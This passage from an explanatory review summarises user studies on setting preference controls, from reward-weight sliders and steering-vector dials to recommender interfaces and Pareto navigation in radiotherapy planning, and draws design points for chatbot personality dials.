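*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested a related method with people. Participants set sliders separately for each situation, and software inferred one set of weights from all their settings. Thirty people planned routes across a grid with different kinds of terrain. Another 60 planned the movements of a robot arm, using four sliders for its distance from a person's head, their torso, a vase and a table. Everyone also tried the usual method of finding one setting that worked in every situation.

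Working on one situation at a time took 51.4% less time on average than the usual method. In new situations, the shortfall between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour was also 69.8% smaller. The participants were crowdworkers, so the result is more relevant to ordinary users than the studies of specialists are. The software's inference does not explain the whole improvement, because the separate settings still did better when the researchers applied the same kind of inference to the single setting.

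The method helped most when each situation involved three or four of the five attributes. Both methods were easy with two attributes, and with all five, each situation was about as hard as the whole problem. The time saving was clear with five situations but not with three, seven or nine.

The researchers showed participants the path they were supposed to produce, so this study, too, tested only how well people turn a known goal into weights. The method also assumes that the same true weights apply everywhere. If a chatbot user wants different amounts of warmth for a conversation about grief and a question about train times, the system should keep both settings instead of looking for a compromise.

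People who choose their own test cases may miss the ones that would reveal a problem. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have software choose the cases. After each revision, the software looks for the situation where a new setting would reveal the most about what the person really wants. The current reward often fails in these situations.

Fourteen robotics experts used the method to set reward weights for a simulated car that had to merge into another lane. After four rounds, the resulting rewards led to fewer collisions and other violations, on average, than rewards the experts had tuned on random situations or on the most crowded roads. Crowded roads were less useful because the experts had often already dealt with the problems that arose there. In one of the cases the method proposed, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. Other cases ended in near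 misses, which a count of collisions would not have included.

Similarly, when a user turns up warmth, a chatbot company could show how the chatbot would now reply to a message that expresses both sadness and a false belief, since warm models made many extra errors on such messages. The company would have to point out any error in the reply, because the user may not know the right answer.

### Sliders, written requests and coins

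Users also have to know what to ask for. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool that suggests its own dials. A language model writes 30 versions of a text, and the software finds up to three main differences among them and turns each into a slider labeled, for example, "Formality" or "Vividness". Moving a slider applies a steering vector, the push on a model's internal activity described earlier.

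Sixteen people revised the same five texts with these sliders and with written prompts. They took an average of 3.2 minutes per text with the sliders and 5.7 minutes with prompts, and 14 said the sliders took less effort. All 16 agreed that the sliders covered qualities they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. The sliders may have reminded people of preferences they already had, or they may have created new ones.

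People did not clearly feel more in control with the method that took less effort. Nine felt more in control with the sliders and seven with prompts, and they split evenly on which they would use for their own writing. The researchers had asked them to rely on the sliders during the slider tasks, but several wanted to use both, much as Facebook now combines a topic list with written requests. People rated their success about equally with either method, and no independent judges assessed the texts, so the study does not show that the sliders improved the writing.

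The form of the control can also change the weights people choose. In *Comparing User Interfaces for Customizing Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024) randomly gave 121 people one of four interfaces for balancing relevance (how well a film matched the person's predicted taste), diversity and novelty in film recommendations. The first had ordinary sliders. The second looked identical but secretly added weight to relevance. The third offered five options for each quality, from "less" to "more", relative to the previous setting. The fourth had people divide virtual coins among the three qualities.

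| Interface | Average weight on relevance | Recommended films that people selected | Average rating of the list (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders | 0.51 | 32% | 2.74 |
| Sliders with hidden extra relevance | 0.62 | 31% | 2.95 |
| Less-to-more options | 0.53 | 31% | 2.85 |
| Coins | 0.42 | 25% | 2.57 |

People found the coins easy to use, but the coins led to the worst results, probably because people gave relevance less weight. The other three interfaces did about equally well. People understood the purpose of the less-to-more options better than that of the sliders, perhaps because it is easier to say "more than last time" than to choose a position on a scale with no obvious meaning. The hidden correction did not significantly improve results, and it meant the system no longer followed the user's setting.

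More worryingly, people gave the lists they had customised an average rating of only 2.78. Everyone also saw a second list, based on relevance alone and not on their settings, and rated it 3.36 on average. In the MovieLens experiment, however, people preferred the lists they had tuned. They had watched each list change as they pressed the buttons, whereas Dokoupil and colleagues' participants adjusted their settings and then received a new list of different films. Seeing the effect immediately may explain the difference, but the studies differed in other ways too. Dokoupil and colleagues also suggest that the benefits of diversity and novelty may take longer than their 15-minute session to appear.

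### Sliders with overlapping effects

Two sliders are harder to set when each one also changes what the other controls. Suppose that moving a "warmth" slider up by 1 raises warmth by 1 and enthusiasm by 0.5, and that moving an "enthusiasm" slider up by 1 raises enthusiasm by 1 and warmth by 0.5. A user wants 2 more points of warmth and no extra enthusiasm. Moving the warmth slider up by 2 also adds 1 point of enthusiasm. Moving the enthusiasm slider down by 1 removes that point but cuts the gain in warmth to 1.5, so the user has to raise the warmth slider again. The right setting is 2.67 up on warmth and 1.33 down on enthusiasm, which few people would guess.

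*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a pilot study in which 15 students tried to recreate pictures of animals. One of the two interfaces had eight sliders, and some participants said overlapping effects made it hard to change one thing at a time. The other, which used a map of possible images and grids of variations, was slower and no more accurate, but participants found it easier to get started with. Some suggested using the map to find a good starting point and sliders for the final adjustments.

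The DimSteer sliders overlapped as well. Participants gave a middling average answer when asked whether each slider changed only what its label described. A designer who has measured the overlap can make the interface correct for it, so that moving "warmth" also adjusts enthusiasm in the opposite direction. This works only if the overlap stays roughly the same across requests.

### Choosing among finished plans in radiotherapy

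Hayes and colleagues recommend letting people choose among results, and doctors use a version of this approach in radiotherapy. A radiotherapy plan has to give a tumour enough radiation while sparing the organs around it, and sparing one organ can mean a higher dose to another. Traditionally, a planner gives each goal a weight, waits for software to calculate a plan and tries again if the plan is poor.

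In Pareto navigation, the software first calculates many plans along the Pareto front, the set of best possible compromises. The clinician then moves sliders and sees the doses change immediately. A slider might show the average dose to a salivary gland, so the clinician chooses a result in familiar units instead of a weight.

In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners* (Kierkels, Visser and colleagues, 2015), novices planned treatment this way for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. Two specialists rated these plans and the patients' conventional plans without knowing which was which. Kierkels and colleagues conclude that navigation lets less experienced planners produce high-quality plans efficiently. However, the two sets of plans came from different software, so the comparison did not test navigation alone.

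Physicians can also do the navigating themselves. *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) was a pilot study that tested whether this was feasible, using 22 past patients. In another study, by Xiao and colleagues, the median planning time was about 12 minutes for physicians and 9 for specialist planners.

*Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* (2024) is the study most relevant to a dial that someone sets once. At each of two institutions, clinicians used Pareto navigation to set an automatic planner's priorities by looking at results for 10 past prostate patients. The planner then produced plans for 20 other patients at each institution, and these were markedly better on most measures than the plans those patients had received. The chosen priorities therefore also worked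 for other patients with the same disease.

It is less clear how much the clinician's own choice adds. *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* (2026) reports that software that automated the process produced plans no worse than manual ones, though the sample was small. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* (2018) warns that choosing among so many trade-offs is demanding for physicians with little navigation experience, and that results vary with experience. *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)* (2025) leaves open whether navigation leads to better decisions for individual patients. These studies judged the plans by radiation doses and expert ratings, not by patients' later health.

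Chatbot companies would find this harder. Clinicians agree on how to measure dose, and the software can calculate the options for one patient in advance. A chatbot company can't prepare answers to every future question, but it could show the same few conversations at several settings and let the user choose which set of responses they prefer.

### Few dials, safe ranges, previews, expiry and easy reset

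Experiments support showing only a few dials at once. *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) asked 138 people to recreate pictures of faces using between one and ten sliders. It estimates that each extra slider increased the number of adjustments by 19%, and people also ended up further from the target. It recommends three to five sliders at most. These sliders had no labels, so people might cope with more if the labels were clear. However, Twitter users also recognised their own feeds less often after moving several labelled sliders. The main argument against a low limit is that it leaves some preferences with no dial. As a compromise, DimSteer can generate many different dials but suggests at most three for any one text.

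The experimental evidence on previews is mixed. Dang and colleagues gave some sliders a strip of small pictures showing what different positions would produce. People moved these sliders past the right position 28% less often, but the researchers found no evidence that they finished faster or more accurately. Reading the previews may have taken as much time as it saved. Previews also show only the cases the designer selected, so a preview of friendly replies would not reveal extra medical errors. Including cases likely to go wrong is a sensible precaution, but He and Dragan tested it with experts tuning a car, not with consumers.

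Experiments with the systems themselves support restricting dials to safe ranges. Pushing a steering vector too far can weaken the intended trait and damage the text, and extreme slider positions distorted the faces in a pilot for GANSlider. None of these experiments compared how well people do with and without a limit, so choosing one is a matter of judgement. A tight limit can frustrate people with unusual needs. Limiting each slider separately may also not make combinations safe. DimSteer limits each slider to a push of 1.5 times the size of the model's internal activity, but its suggested sliders push at right angles to each other, so three at their limits produce a combined push of √(3 × 1.5²), or about 2.6 times that size. A designer could limit the combined push as well.

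None of the studies described here compared settings that expire with settings that last, so whether dial settings should expire is a matter of judgement. Expiry would protect people who set a dial once and forget it, and the month-long chatbot trial suggests that some would want to change a friendly setting after a few weeks. But automatic expiry could undo a setting that someone chose carefully to break a habit. A reminder showing the current setting, with the option to keep it, would avoid that but would occasionally interrupt people.

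The case for an easy reset also rests mostly on judgement, because no experiment covered here measured whether people set dials better with one. Participants in both image studies asked for an undo or reset button, and one radiotherapy program recently added a way to undo the last slider move. A reset takes little effort to add and makes experimenting less risky. With a language model, though, returning a slider to its old position may not bring back the old answer, because the model can write something different each time. Mallavarapu and Gu dealt with this by saving each draft, so returning to an earlier setting restored the same text.
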